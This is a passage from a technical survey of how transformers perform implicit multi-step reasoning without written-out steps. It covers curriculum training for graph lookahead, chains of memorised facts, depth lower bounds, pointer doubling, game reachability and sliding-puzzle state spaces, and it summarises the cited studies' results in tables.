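Saparov and colleagues suggested that starting with easier examples might help. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, including Saparov, 2026) tests this on language models. Its graph problems are sentences with invented words, such as "Everyone that is kacown is upocoo". The model is told that Steven is aqyqoj and must output the next step in a proof that he is xwohoo, without writing any reasoning first.

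Training runs in stages. In each stage, lookaheads are spread evenly from 1 to a maximum $L$. When the model gets 98% of the last 800 examples right, $L$ increases by a fixed step $s$, and the pool of invented words grows too. Easier problems stay in the training data to prevent forgetting. The published examples of the hardest problems in a stage are star graphs with two branches of length $L$, so their lookahead is directly comparable to Xu and colleagues' $m$.

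With $s=8$, Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% accuracy on new problems with lookaheads up to 256. The same model trained on the full range from the start levelled off at about 45%, which is lower than picking one of the two exits at random would score on the hardest problems.

The 98% is an average over all lookaheads from 1 to 256. A model that was perfect up to some length and guessed beyond it would need to be perfect up to about 246 to get the same average, so the average doesn't hide a failure on the longest lookaheads.

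The model trained without a curriculum reached 98% at every maximum depth up to 128, but used 1.25 to 2.27 times as much computation as the model trained with one. Its training data already mixed easy and hard problems, as Saparov and colleagues' balanced distribution did. That mixture was enough to reach a depth of 128, but raising the maximum gradually became essential somewhere between 128 and 256.

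The step size $s$ also matters. Training stalled at a maximum lookahead of 128 with $s=64$ and 192 with $s=32$. Very small steps made training slow. After 300,000 PFLOPs (one PFLOP is $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations), the lookahead had reached only 145 with $s=1$ and 212 with $s=4$, compared with 256 with $s=8$ and $s=16$. Extra branches also slowed training. After 100,000 PFLOPs, the model had reached a lookahead of 128 when the hardest problems had two branches, 72 when they had three and 64 when they had four.

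Pretrained models reached much greater search depths than randomly initialized ones with the same computation. With 1.5 million PFLOPs and $s=1$, Pythia-1.4B (from a family of open models of different sizes) reached depth 63 from pretrained weights and 23 from random ones, and Qwen3-0.6B reached 244 and 35. To match the depths reached from random weights, pretrained Pythia needed about 53 times less computation and pretrained Qwen3 about 117 times less. Pretraining is probably also why Xu and colleagues' models needed so few graphs.

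### Ceilings and layer counts

Progress slowed as the lookahead grew. Pythia-1.4B spent about 42% of its computation on the last five of its 75 stages. Huang and colleagues fitted the curve

$$L = L_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-(C/C_0)^{\kappa}}\right),$$

in which $C$ is the computation spent so far and $L_{\max}$ is a ceiling that the model approaches but never passes. Their paper doesn't give layer counts, but the developers' configurations do:

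| Model | Layers | Deepest stage completed, $s=1$ | Fitted ceiling (95% interval) | Distance covered at one step per layer from both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 9 | no fit | 22 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 46 | 51 (49–57) | 46 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 75 | 82 (78–83) | 46 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 133 | 235 (175–315) | 62 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 244 | 324 (304–404) | 54 |

Models with the same number of layers can have different ceilings. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers, but the intervals for their fitted ceilings don't overlap. Qwen3-0.6B has four fewer layers than Pythia-2.8B but a higher fitted ceiling, though their intervals overlap slightly. Starting Qwen3-0.6B from random weights lowers its fitted ceiling from 324 to about 120 without changing its architecture.

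Vector length doesn't explain the differences either. Pythia-1.4B's vectors are twice as long as Pythia-410M's, which could account for the gap between those two models, but Qwen3-0.6B's vectors are as short as Pythia-410M's.

The contrast with Xu and colleagues' results is even larger. Qwen2.5-7B learned to look ahead three steps, while Qwen3-0.6B, which has the same 28 layers but less than a tenth of the parameters, learned to look ahead 256.

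Huang and colleagues call $L_{\max}$ the "maximum intrinsic lookahead", but it also depends on the training procedure. With $s=8$, Qwen3-0.6B reached 256 with about a sixth of the computation it needed to reach 244 with $s=1$, the setting used for the fitted ceilings. The evidence for a ceiling is weaker for some models than for others. For Pythia-1.4B, a curve with a ceiling, fitted to the first 70% of the stages, predicted the later ones far better than a power law, which has no ceiling. Pythia-2.8B had reached only 57% of its fitted ceiling, and in a test based on the number of training steps per stage, the two curves predicted equally well. All runs used a single random seed.

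### Whether 256 steps requires doubling

A 28-layer network cannot achieve a lookahead of 256 by searching one step per layer, even from both ends. Only Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M had lookaheads that such a search could cover. To match its result with a two-ended search, Pythia-410M would have to use every layer for the search, which is unlikely because it also has to process words that span several tokens.

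But 256 steps don't require doubling. Suppose every node's position extends its own pointer by just one step per layer, while the final position jumps along whatever pointer it finds at its current node. In layer $\ell$, that pointer is $\ell-1$ steps long, so $n$ layers cover

$$1 + 2 + \dots + (n-1) = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

steps. For 28 layers, this is 378, more than the ceiling fitted to Qwen3-0.6B. For 24 and 32 layers, it is 276 and 496, well above the Pythia ceilings. The sub-paths that Brinkmann and colleagues found in their tree-climbing network work in a similar way, though they start only from certain nodes. Doubling would need about ten layers for 256 steps and would reach far beyond 324 with 28.

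The rules come in random order, so the causal mask hinders both methods. Qwen3-0.6B must get around this somehow, perhaps by using the positions after the last rule, which can attend to the whole list.

A shortcut that avoids the search seems unlikely on the hardest problems, because the two branches have the same length, the words are invented, and swapping the ends of two corresponding rules changes the answer. The program that generates the problems could still introduce an accidental cue. Huang and colleagues measured only the answers, not what the layers compute, so the algorithm is still unknown.

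The way training progressed suggests that the model hadn't learned a fully general doubling procedure. With such a procedure, it would handle a lookahead of 192 almost as soon as it could handle 128, because both need eight doublings or fewer. Yet with $s=64$, training stalled at exactly that point, and with $s=1$, later stages took much more training than earlier ones. Longer prompts may make individual lookups harder, though, which could also slow a network that does use doubling.

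Results on other tasks are mixed. Huang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-1.7B up to a lookahead of 48 and compared it with a copy trained without the curriculum. The curriculum model did better on 11 of 14 reasoning benchmarks, eight of them by a statistically significant margin, with a gain of 14.3 percentage points on one set of logic problems. But the original model, before any of this training, did better than the curriculum model on four of the 14, and a model fine-tuned only on ordinary instructions did better on six.

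### When some problems are too hard

A curriculum keeps problems within reach, and the work of Ye and colleagues on undirected graphs shows how problems beyond a network's capacity can mislead training. The equations of their simplified transformer show where its capacity of $3^L$ comes from. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix with ones on the diagonal and $I$ the identity matrix. The input is $h = [I, A]$, one row per node. With suitable weights, and leaving out a scaling factor, attention computes

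$$h h^{\top} h = (I + A^2)\,[I, A] = [\,I + A^2,\; A + A^3\,].$$

Each layer multiplies three copies of the network's current representation, so the highest power of $A$ grows from 1 to 3 to 9, and the search radius grows with it.

Node names carry no information in this task, so Ye and colleagues assume weights that treat all nodes alike. Any such weight matrix splits into two parts. One compares two nodes' rows position by position to find the nodes they have in common, which is the search above. The other adds up each row's entries regardless of which nodes they belong to. Applied to $A$, this second part gives each pair of nodes the product of their numbers of edges, which is the shortcut that caused the standard transformer's errors on separate chains.

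This split explains the effect of the training graphs. Training on disconnected graphs reduces the weight of the second part, the shortcut, because it predicts connections that don't exist. Training on connected graphs with a diameter above $3^L$ increases that weight, because the shortcut correctly marks distant pairs as connected when the search can't reach them. In an experiment with one layer, both parts grew for roughly the first 200 of 10,000 training steps, and then the search became dominant while the shortcut shrank. When training included no graphs beyond the network's capacity, the search accounted for nearly all of the weights.

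Training only on graphs that are too easy also causes trouble. A one-layer network has a capacity of diameter 3, and it did best when the training graphs had a maximum diameter of 3. With a maximum of 2, it solved short test chains but not longer ones, and with a maximum of 4, it struggled on both. A small share of graphs beyond capacity did no harm, and the network still made perfect predictions on new chains as long as the search made up roughly 90% of its weights.

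The theory doesn't explain everything Ye and colleagues observed. They also tried deeper standard transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, but the added layers didn't lead to a better algorithm, and these models failed the test on separate chains too. Graphs beyond capacity can't be the cause, because no 20-node graph has a diameter above 19 and three layers already have a capacity of 27. The lack of graphs with diameters near the deeper models' larger capacity may partly explain the failure.

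### Why the results fit together

The studies differ most in whether training rewards partial progress:

| Training problems | Network | Lookahead reached |
|---|---|---|
| One length, whole path as the answer (Bachmann and Nagarajan) | Several, including GPT-2 large | None |
| One length, first node as the answer (Xu and colleagues) | 8 to 32 layers, from scratch | 3 |
| One length, first node as the answer (Xu and colleagues) | Pretrained language models | 3 to 5 |
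| All lengths up to 20 (Saparov and colleagues) | 6 layers, no causal mask | 20 |
| All lengths up to 128 (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen3-0.6B | 128 |
| All lengths up to 256 (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen3-0.6B | Failed (45% correct) |
| Maximum length raised from 8 to 256 (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen3-0.6B | 256 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument predicts this pattern. Suppose each step has ten candidate operations. If every problem has ten steps, training has to find all ten correct operations at once, which is one combination in ten billion. If the data also include shorter problems of every length, training can find the operations one by one, in about $10 \times 10 = 100$ tries. A uniform mixture helps less as the range of lengths grows, because easy problems become rarer. With lengths up to 256, fewer than one problem in 50 has a lookahead of four or less, which may be why the mixture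 failed there.

The pattern also fits Merrill and Sabharwal's networks, which had to be trained on gradually longer sequences, and Ye and colleagues' task, in which every graph has both easy and hard pairs of nodes.

Xu and colleagues' result also conflicts less with Bachmann and Nagarajan's than it seems to. Both studies found complete failure on longer branches, and Xu and colleagues' successes at $m=3$ come from branches shorter than those Bachmann and Nagarajan examined. Xu and colleagues conclude that strategies for deeper search may have to be taught explicitly, as the curriculum does, or written out. They don't claim that such search is impossible within a forward pass.

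The findings on model size are harder to reconcile. Saparov and colleagues found no clear benefit from larger networks, but the fitted ceilings of the Pythia models rise from 51 to 235 as the models grow from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Saparov and colleagues trained their models from scratch, whereas the Pythia models were pretrained, so the larger Pythia models may have started with better building blocks for search.

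Nobody in these studies trained a network at a single depth with an unlimited supply of new graphs. Xu and colleagues trained each of their 32B models on 2,000 graphs, whereas Huang and colleagues' settings imply at least 153,600 problems in every stage of the curriculum. Part of the gap between search depths of 5 and 256 could therefore come from the amount of training rather than the mixture of depths.

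## Chains of facts stored in the weights

Qwen3-0.6B learned to look 256 steps ahead when the prompt listed every edge. Models search far fewer steps ahead when they have to recall the edges from their weights. Even some of the largest open models of 2026 often fail to connect two facts they know.

The question "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" contains no edges, because they are stored in the weights. Suppose Jennifer's instructor is Robert and Robert's teacher is Emma. Pointer doubling needs a position for every node, but here only Jennifer has one. No position can look up Robert's teacher until the network has recalled that Robert is Jennifer's instructor. The weights also don't change during a forward pass, so the network can't replace the stored fact about Robert's teacher with a pointer that leads further along the chain.

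The question also determines which relation to follow at each step, so a pointer prepared in advance would help with only one combination of relations. The obvious method is to recall Robert in one layer and Emma in a later one.

### How much training two, three and four hops take

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network can learn to follow chains of facts stored in its weights. The dataset has 500 invented people in five groups of 100. Each person has 20 relations, such as instructor, teacher and boss, and each relation leads to a randomly chosen person in the next group up. Every question starts from someone in the bottom group, so a chain of four hops ends in the top group.

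Yao and colleagues trained separate networks for two, three and four hops. Each had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 model (12 layers, 12 heads and vectors of length 768) and started from random weights. The training text contained all the single facts, plus a sample of questions that each chain $k$ facts, with answers but no intermediate steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions that weren't in the training text; guessing within the right group would score 1%.

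| Training questions | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 99.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 200,000 | | 94.6 | 3.7 |
| 400,000 | | 100 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | | | 6.3 |
| 2,000,000 | | | 100 |

Compared with two hops, three hops took 10 times as many training questions and four hops took 100 times as many. On a smaller set with 250 people and 10 relations, the factors were 5 and 20. Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. Their evidence covers only three chain lengths and a coarse grid of training set sizes, and they never tried fewer than 20,000 questions for two hops. The number of possible questions grows even faster, by a factor of 20 per hop. The successful three-hop network was trained on a quarter of all possible questions, and the four-hop network on an eighth.

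Larger networks didn't need less data. On the smaller set, networks with up to 770 million parameters had the same thresholds. Starting from pretrained GPT-2 weights didn't lower the thresholds on the larger set either.

To find out why longer chains need so much training data, Yao and colleagues limited how many relations could appear in the first two hops. When each of these hops always used the same relation, the network learned four-hop questions from only 20,000 examples. They infer that the data requirement comes from the number of relation combinations, not the number of facts in the chain. But with the first two relations fixed, the network could also memorise where those two hops lead for each of the 100 starting people. It would then need three lookups instead of four, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the two causes.

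### One hop after another

Yao and colleagues then examined the successful four-hop network. Linear probes could read all the intermediate people from the last token of the prompt, but not reliably from any earlier token. To check whether the network uses this information, they replaced the last token's vector after a given layer with the vector from another question whose chain had a different person at one chosen hop and the same people at the other hops.

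Replacing the first person had its largest effect in layer 1 and little effect later. Replacing the second person mainly affected layers 2 and 3, and the effects of replacing later people followed in order. This is good evidence that the network resolves one hop after another at a single position.

They also trained networks with fewer layers on the smaller set, using amounts of data that were enough for 12 layers. These are the percentages of correct answers:

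| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 13 | 25 |
| 3 | 96 | 55 | 38 |
| 4 | 97 | 100 | 83 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

Accuracy first passes 90% when the network has one more layer than there are hops, as one would expect if each hop takes a layer. But shallower networks might only need more data or longer training, so the table doesn't show that they lack the capacity.

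Training on a curriculum reduced the number of four-hop questions the network needed from 2 million to 100,000. It trained first on two-hop questions, then on two- and three-hop questions, and finally on all three lengths. Counting the easier questions, it saw about 232,000, still almost nine times fewer. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped only a little, although mixtures worked up to a lookahead of 128 when the graph was in the prompt. Yao and colleagues found that with the curriculum, the network builds the lookup for the first hop in the early layers and then adds later hops on top. Without it, the lookups for the first three hops all appeared at about the same time, around training step 17,000.

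### What the depth bound requires

Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on depth. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of entities (the people in the example). A transformer with $L$ layers, $H$ heads and vectors of $d$ numbers with $p$ bits each must satisfy

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

to answer all questions with $k$ hops, under these conditions:

- The network has a causal mask, and the question names all the relations before the entity.
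- The attention weights may depend on the relations but not on the entity.
- $k$ is at most $|\mathcal{E}| - 2$.
- The bound holds for some set of relations, the worst case, and other sets may allow shortcuts.

The proof again uses two players, Alice, who knows the relations, and Bob, who knows the entity. The mask lets Alice compute everything before the entity on her own. To compute the rest, Bob needs the weighted sum that each head copies from Alice's part of the text to each of the last four tokens. The attention weights don't depend on Bob's entity, so Alice can compute these sums and send them in at most $4LHdp$ bits. She must send a different message for each function that $k$ relations can form together.

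Composing just two relations can produce many functions. The first moves every entity except a "sink" one place around a ring. The second sends one particular entity on the ring to the sink and leaves the rest alone. Sequences of $k$ such relations that never use the second twice in a row all give different functions, and there are at least $(3/2)^k$ of them. Telling them apart takes more than $k/2$ bits, which gives the bound $4LHdp \ge k/2$.

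Yao and colleagues' own network has $d = 768$ and $H = 12$. With 32-bit numbers, $8pdH$ is about 2.4 million, so the bound is about two millionths of a layer for four hops and doesn't require a second layer until the question has more than 2.4 million hops.

The bound is this weak because the proof counts bits rather than lookups. Alice could send just the names of the relations, which takes one bit per hop when there are two relations. Bob could then find the answer in one feed-forward step, because the proof puts no limit on what that step can compute. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a network has to resolve hops one after another. Yao and colleagues present the theorem as a trade-off between width and depth and say it remains open whether the attention condition can be dropped. They see no obvious way that entity-dependent attention would help.

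They also cite a result that, if a standard conjecture about circuits is true, no fixed number of layers is enough for every $k$, even with only five entities. The result doesn't establish how fast the number of layers has to grow with $k$, and it is consistent with logarithmic growth.

### Composing relations before the entity is known

A network could save depth by working out "teacher of the instructor" before it reads "Jennifer". The causal mask allows this because the relations come first. But the result has to cover everyone the question might name next, so it is a table with one answer per entity. Without further structure, this table takes $|\mathcal{E}| \log_2 |\mathcal{E}|$ bits.

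| Entities | Bits per table | Vector length needed at 16 bits per number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 1 |
| 100 | 664 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 132,877 | 8,305 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 million | 1.25 million |

These lengths assume perfect compression, so a real network would need more. In Yao and colleagues' larger set, a relation at any one hop maps 100 people to 100 others, and that table would easily fit into 768 numbers. The table for a language model that knows a million entities would not fit.

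The network must also merge two tables into one. The simplest way uses one feed-forward unit for every possible combination of start, middle and end. For 100 people that takes a million units, but each layer of the network has only 3,072. For five entities, 125 units are enough. The permutation task on which Merrill and Sabharwal trained their networks is this same problem with five objects, and the depth grew with the logarithm of the sequence length. So whether a chain of memorised functions needs one layer per step depends on how many entities there are.

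Alternatively, the network could memorise composed relations in its weights. The vector then only has to identify the pair of relations, which takes about 9 bits. To answer four-hop questions in two lookups, the network would need to store the 400 possible pairs for the first two hops and the 400 for the last two, each for 100 people. That is 80,000 composed facts, compared with the 8,000 single facts that the questions use. This is not much for a network trained on 2 million questions, but the patching results show that the network learned the hop-by-hop method instead. A language model with 1,000 relations would have a million pairs and could memorise only common ones, such as "mother of a parent", for which English has the word "grandmother".

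### Reachability learned in advance

In the extreme case, a network could memorise the result of the whole search. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) study path-finding in one fixed graph that the network learns during training. Each training example lists a source, a target and a path between them. They prove that a network with one layer, one head and vectors whose length is proportional to the number of nodes can find paths between any two connected nodes.

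The feed-forward step stores which nodes are neighbours, and the attention step stores which nodes can reach each target. For the next node $k$, given the current node $i$ and the target $t$, the network adds two stored numbers:

$$\text{score}(k) = W^M_{i,k} + W^V_{t,k}$$

The score is high only if $k$ is a neighbour of $i$ and can reach $t$. The model does no search in the forward pass, so one layer is enough at any distance.

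However, ordinary training stores only part of the reachability table in the weights. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified one-layer network, that training keeps lowering $W^V_{t,k}$ if $k$ never appears as a next node on a training path to $t$, even if $k$ can reach $t$. Suppose the training data include a path from A through B to C, and another from C through D to E. The network learns that B leads to C and that D leads to E, but it doesn't combine the two paths to learn that B leads to E. If A has several possible next nodes and the target is E, the table doesn't favor B.

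Experiments with standard transformers on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes were consistent with this. Wang and colleagues grouped the test questions by the distance from the source to the nearest node that had appeared on a training path to the target. Accuracy was high when that node was the source or one of its neighbours, and in most cases much lower when it was further away. Networks with six layers and six heads had the same problem. In principle they could have used the extra layers to chain stored edges, but the training loss did little to encourage this.

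Noroozizadeh and colleagues' networks learned which distant nodes of a memorised star graph share a branch, although no single edge contains this information. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that current transformers can't learn transitive reachability from next-token training is therefore too strong as a general claim.

### The same fact at different depths

A model with enough layers can still fail to answer hop by hop, because a later hop can't use a fact that only the early layers store. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) attribute failures on chained questions to this limit.

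In one experiment, networks were trained on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-hop questions. The questions left out 5% of the facts, so the networks saw those facts only on their own. An ordinary eight-layer network never learned to answer two-hop questions made of two such facts, however long it trained. Its vectors contained the right intermediate entity, but it failed at the second hop.

Kohli and colleagues also trained a looped transformer, which runs the same four layers several times in each forward pass, so a fact learned once is available at every hop. The network learned to answer these questions after about 7,000 epochs (passes through the training data) with two loops, and after about 2,000 with four. Extra loops at test time also let looped networks follow longer chains than they had seen in training, but too many loops made the answers worse.

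In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) removed selected facts from the second hop of all training questions but kept them in the first hop. Their networks then failed on new questions that needed these facts in the second hop and did as well as before on the others. So a network has to be trained on a fact in the same hop where it will later use it.

The data requirements that Yao and colleagues measured seem low compared with what ordinary text would require. Their questions always start from the bottom group, so the network reaches each person at only one hop and needs each fact at only one depth. In ordinary text, a question could need the same fact at its first, second or fourth step.

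*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a similar limitation in language models. After fine-tuning on invented facts, models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one of the two was real. Real facts probably help because they appear in many contexts during pretraining, including as later steps of a chain.

### Whether pretrained models resolve hops in order

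*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises early work as showing that models often fail a two-hop question even when they answer both of its parts correctly. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues (2024) copied vectors from later layers back into earlier layers and found that the models answered more multi-hop questions correctly. This suggests that models often fail because they identify the intermediate entity only after the layers that could have used it.

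A model may answer correctly without combining facts, because it has seen the first and last entities of a chain in the same texts and simply associates them. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) excluded questions where this could have happened. The best models still combined the facts 80% of the time when the intermediate entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

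Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) question in *Layer-Order Inversion* whether models work through longer chains in order. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops. When Llama 3 knew all the single facts, it correctly answered 59% of two-hop questions, 41% of three-hop questions and 41% of four-hop questions. GPT-J got 44%, 27% and 19%.

Liu and colleagues checked which entities a vector contains by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model describe what the vector represents. They did this for every layer and noted the earliest one at which the model named each entity. If the model resolves hops in order, the first intermediate entity should appear at an earlier layer than the final answer. Among correctly answered questions where both appeared, Llama 3 named the answer at the earlier layer in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop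 questions.

The averages are less clear. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average (at the last token), and the first intermediate entity at layer 5.6 (at the token that names the start of the chain). After Liu and colleagues filtered out descriptions that were probably noise, the gap shrank to between 0.2 and 0.8 layers. In GPT-J, and in Llama 3 on shorter chains, the first intermediate entity appeared before the answer on average.

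An early answer also may not come from reasoning. Descriptions of early-layer vectors often name common entities, such as large countries, whatever the question. Liu and colleagues looked only at correctly answered questions, which favours cases where such a guess happens to be right. They interpret the early signal as something like intuition, where the model recalls a likely answer from the question's wording before working through the chain. They found that disturbing the early layers at the last tokens affected GPT-J's answers more than Llama 3's, so the weaker model seems to rely more on this signal.

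Methods that read entities from vectors can also mislead by finding an intermediate entity that the network can't yet use to answer new questions. In Ye, Yao and colleagues' networks, the intermediate entity was readable in 92% of cases while the networks were still memorising and couldn't yet answer new two-hop questions. Yao and colleagues' evidence for hop-by-hop lookup is stronger because they also changed the vectors and measured the effect on the answer. They also used invented facts, so the answers couldn't come from associations in ordinary text. A pretrained model probably uses both hop-by-hop lookup and association, and when it recalls an answer by association, the number of hops is a poor guide to the number of layers it needed.

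### How many hops the models of 2026 can follow

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared chaining memorised facts with chaining facts given in the prompt. They tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off, so the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Each question chains one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. For example, "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" chains two facts. There are 200 chains of each length. To rule out the most obvious shortcuts, they removed chains in which two non-neighbouring entities have a direct link in Wikidata.

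They asked each question in three ways:

- From memory, with no facts in the prompt. They scored a model only on chains for which it had answered every single fact correctly.
- From the prompt, with invented names in place of the real ones, so that memory couldn't help. The prompt also contained 16 other chains with the same relations.
- From both, with the facts in the prompt under their real names.

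The table gives the range of scores across three of the largest models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families.

| Hops | From memory | From the prompt | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% | |
| 3 | | at least 94% | |
| 4 | at most 12% | 81% (Kimi) | |
| 6 | 2–6% | 4–29% | 36–71% |

When answering from memory, the models sometimes followed two hops but almost never four. Accuracy fell faster than it would if each extra hop had a fixed chance of failing. The best two-hop score was 64%. A model that succeeded at every further hop at that rate would get $0.64^3$, or about 26%, of four-hop questions right, but no model got more than 12%. Models of this size have dozens of layers, far more than the number of hops. The faster decline fits Kohli and colleagues' account, in which the later facts are missing from the later layers, but Detkov and colleagues measured only the models'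 answers.

When the facts were in the prompt, the models did much better, but they still failed within a few hops. Kimi's score fell from 99% at three hops to 58% at five and 29% at six. At six hops, DeepSeek and Nemotron did no better than picking the end of one of the 17 chains at random, which would score about 6%. Real names helped considerably compared with invented ones. Detkov and colleagues suggest that the models combine the prompt with their memory. Real names also let a model associate the start of a chain with its end.

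The same models did worse on random graphs in the prompt. Given 50 to 60 nodes with an average of three neighbours each, they could almost always name a neighbour of the start node, but they named a node exactly two hops away only 9% to 40% of the time. At three hops, they scored 12% to 24%, which is no better than a random pick because about a quarter of all nodes in such graphs are three hops away. This task is harder than following a chain because the network has to explore several branches and exclude closer nodes.

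The results don't cover closed models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic. They also come from ordinary training and don't show what a curriculum might add. Ordinary pretraining gives smaller models little ability to follow chains of facts, even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on up to a trillion tokens, on questions that require following one link in the prompt and then reading off a birth year. Most scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

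## Games and state spaces too large to list

In a game or puzzle, the prompt describes one position, and the rules generate all the others. There are usually far too many positions to write down, so the prompt doesn't list the edges between them, and a network usually can't memorise every edge. A game also has an opponent, so the step that makes doubling fast no longer works.

### What doubling needs

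Every doubling method described so far relies on three conditions:

- The network keeps a record for every node, because the midpoint of a path could be any of them.
- Each record has room for what it must hold, which is a pointer on a chain and a reachable set on a graph with branches.
- The network can join two stretches of a path before it knows where the search starts, and the joined stretch takes no more room than either piece.

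The question of whether a path exists meets all three when the prompt lists the graph, which is why repeated matrix squaring answers it. The length of the shortest path meets them too. Let $D_0[x,y]$ be the length of the edge from $x$ to $y$, with 0 on the diagonal and infinity where no edge exists. Then repeat

$$D_{j+1}[x,z] = \min_y \big( D_j[x,y] + D_j[y,z] \big).$$

This is matrix squaring with addition in place of multiplication and a minimum in place of the sum, so it is called min-plus squaring. By the same induction as before, $D_j[x,z]$ is the length of the shortest path that uses at most $2^j$ edges. Suppose A→B, B→C and C→D each have length 1 and a direct edge A→D has length 5. The entry for A and D starts at 5, stays at 5 after one round because the shorter route has three edges, and drops to 3 after the second round.

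Storing distances takes more space than storing yes-or-no sets. With 1,024 nodes and edges of length 1, a distance takes 11 bits, so each record grows from 1,024 bits to 11,264. But with distances, the network could always move to the successor closest to the goal, which it can't do with the yes-or-no test in Ma and Sojoudi's construction.

Other searches fail the third condition, such as finding the longest route that never visits a node twice. The longest route from X to Y and the longest from Y to Z may share a node other than Y, and then they can't be joined. The network would have to keep many alternative routes for each pair of nodes, along with the nodes each route uses.

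Adding information to the state sometimes makes it possible to join two stretches of a route. In a maze with locked doors, whether a corridor is open depends on the keys collected earlier, so the state must include those keys as well as the location. But ten keys multiply the number of states by 1,024, and each state needs its own record.

### When an opponent moves in between

Alternating reachability is the problem of deciding whether you can force a game to reach a goal from a given position. The game is a graph whose nodes are positions, some of them goals, and either you or an opponent moves at each one. Every goal is a forced win. A position where you move is a forced win if at least one successor is, and a position where the opponent moves is a forced win if it has successors and all of them are. The forced wins are the positions marked by applying these rules repeatedly from the goals.

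Suppose you are at A and can move to P or Q, and the opponent moves next. From P, the opponent can go to the goal G or to a dead end. From Q, the opponent can go to R or S, and you can move to G from either one. Ordinary search finds the shorter path to G, which goes through P. But the opponent at P will choose the dead end, so you can guarantee a win only by moving to Q.

A network can find this out one half-move (a move by one player) at a time. It marks R and S in the first round, Q in the second and A in the third. One bit per position is enough, but the number of layers grows with the length of the game.

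Doubling would have to combine two rounds into one in advance. Let $F(S)$ be the set of positions marked after one round if the positions in $S$ were marked before it. Without an opponent,

$$F(S \cup T) = F(S) \cup F(T),$$

so it is enough to know what $F$ does to each single node. That information fits in a matrix, which the network can square. With an opponent the equation fails. In the example, Q is in neither $F(\{R\})$ nor $F(\{S\})$, but it is in $F(\{R,S\})$. A network that prepares two rounds in advance may therefore have to record which sets of positions each player can force the game into, and 30 positions already have more than a billion sets.

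Transformers of polynomial size and logarithmic depth probably can't solve alternating reachability on every graph. The problem is P-complete, which means that a fast parallel procedure can translate any problem solvable in polynomial time into it. If such transformers could solve it, all those problems would have fast parallel algorithms. Most theorists believe this is false, but nobody has proved it. The argument also assumes that small, shallow circuits can compute each layer, so it doesn't cover models where the feed-forward step can be any function.

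P-completeness concerns the worst case as graphs grow without limit, so it implies little about any particular game. A game that lasts six half-moves needs only about six rounds, however many positions it has. P-completeness would also be consistent with a depth that grows like the square root of the number of positions.

If the prompt lists a game as a tree, in which each position can be reached in only one way, the number of layers needed can grow with just the logarithm of the number of positions. This doesn't help with a full tree, because the logarithm is about as large as the length of the game. If every position offers two moves and the game lasts 20 half-moves, the tree has about two million positions, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about 21.

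Pointer doubling does help with a long forced line, where every alternative ends the game at once. At each position on the line, the alternatives either settle the result or leave it to the rest of the line. Two such steps combine into one step of the same kind, so doubling works with one extra label per pointer. A forced line of 1,000 half-moves would need about ten rounds of doubling.

### Puzzles whose states don't fit

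A sliding puzzle has no opponent, but it has too many states. In the 3×3 version, eight numbered tiles and a gap can be arranged in $9! = 362{,}880$ ways, and legal moves connect half of them to the solved arrangement. The table shows what doubling would require if the network kept a reachable set for every arrangement, with one bit per arrangement in each set.

| Puzzle | Reachable arrangements | Moves needed in the worst case | Doublings | Bits for all the sets |
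|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×3 | 360 | 21 | 5 | 129,600 |
| 3×3 | 181,440 | 31 | 5 | 33 billion |
| 4×4 | about 10 trillion | 80 | 7 | about $10^{26}$ |

The obstacle here is storing a record of each state, not the number of layers. Seven doublings of path length cover even the 4×4 puzzle, but its prompt has only 16 symbols, and the theorems about logarithmic depth assume that the network has room to represent every node.

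A network of ordinary size can follow a few lines of play, one move per layer. It can also avoid the search by memorising its results. In the 3×3 sliding-tile puzzle, each arrangement's distance from the solution takes five bits to store, or about 113 kilobytes for all of them. A network that had stored these distances could choose a move by comparing those of the arrangements one move away. For the 4×4 puzzle, the table is too large to store, so the network would have to estimate the distance from features such as how far each tile is from its place. Chess programmers call such an estimate an evaluation.

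### Future moves inside a chess network

Lookahead in chess is hard because there are on the order of $10^{44}$ legal positions and the opponent makes every second half-move. Even so, transformers play chess well without any search outside the network.

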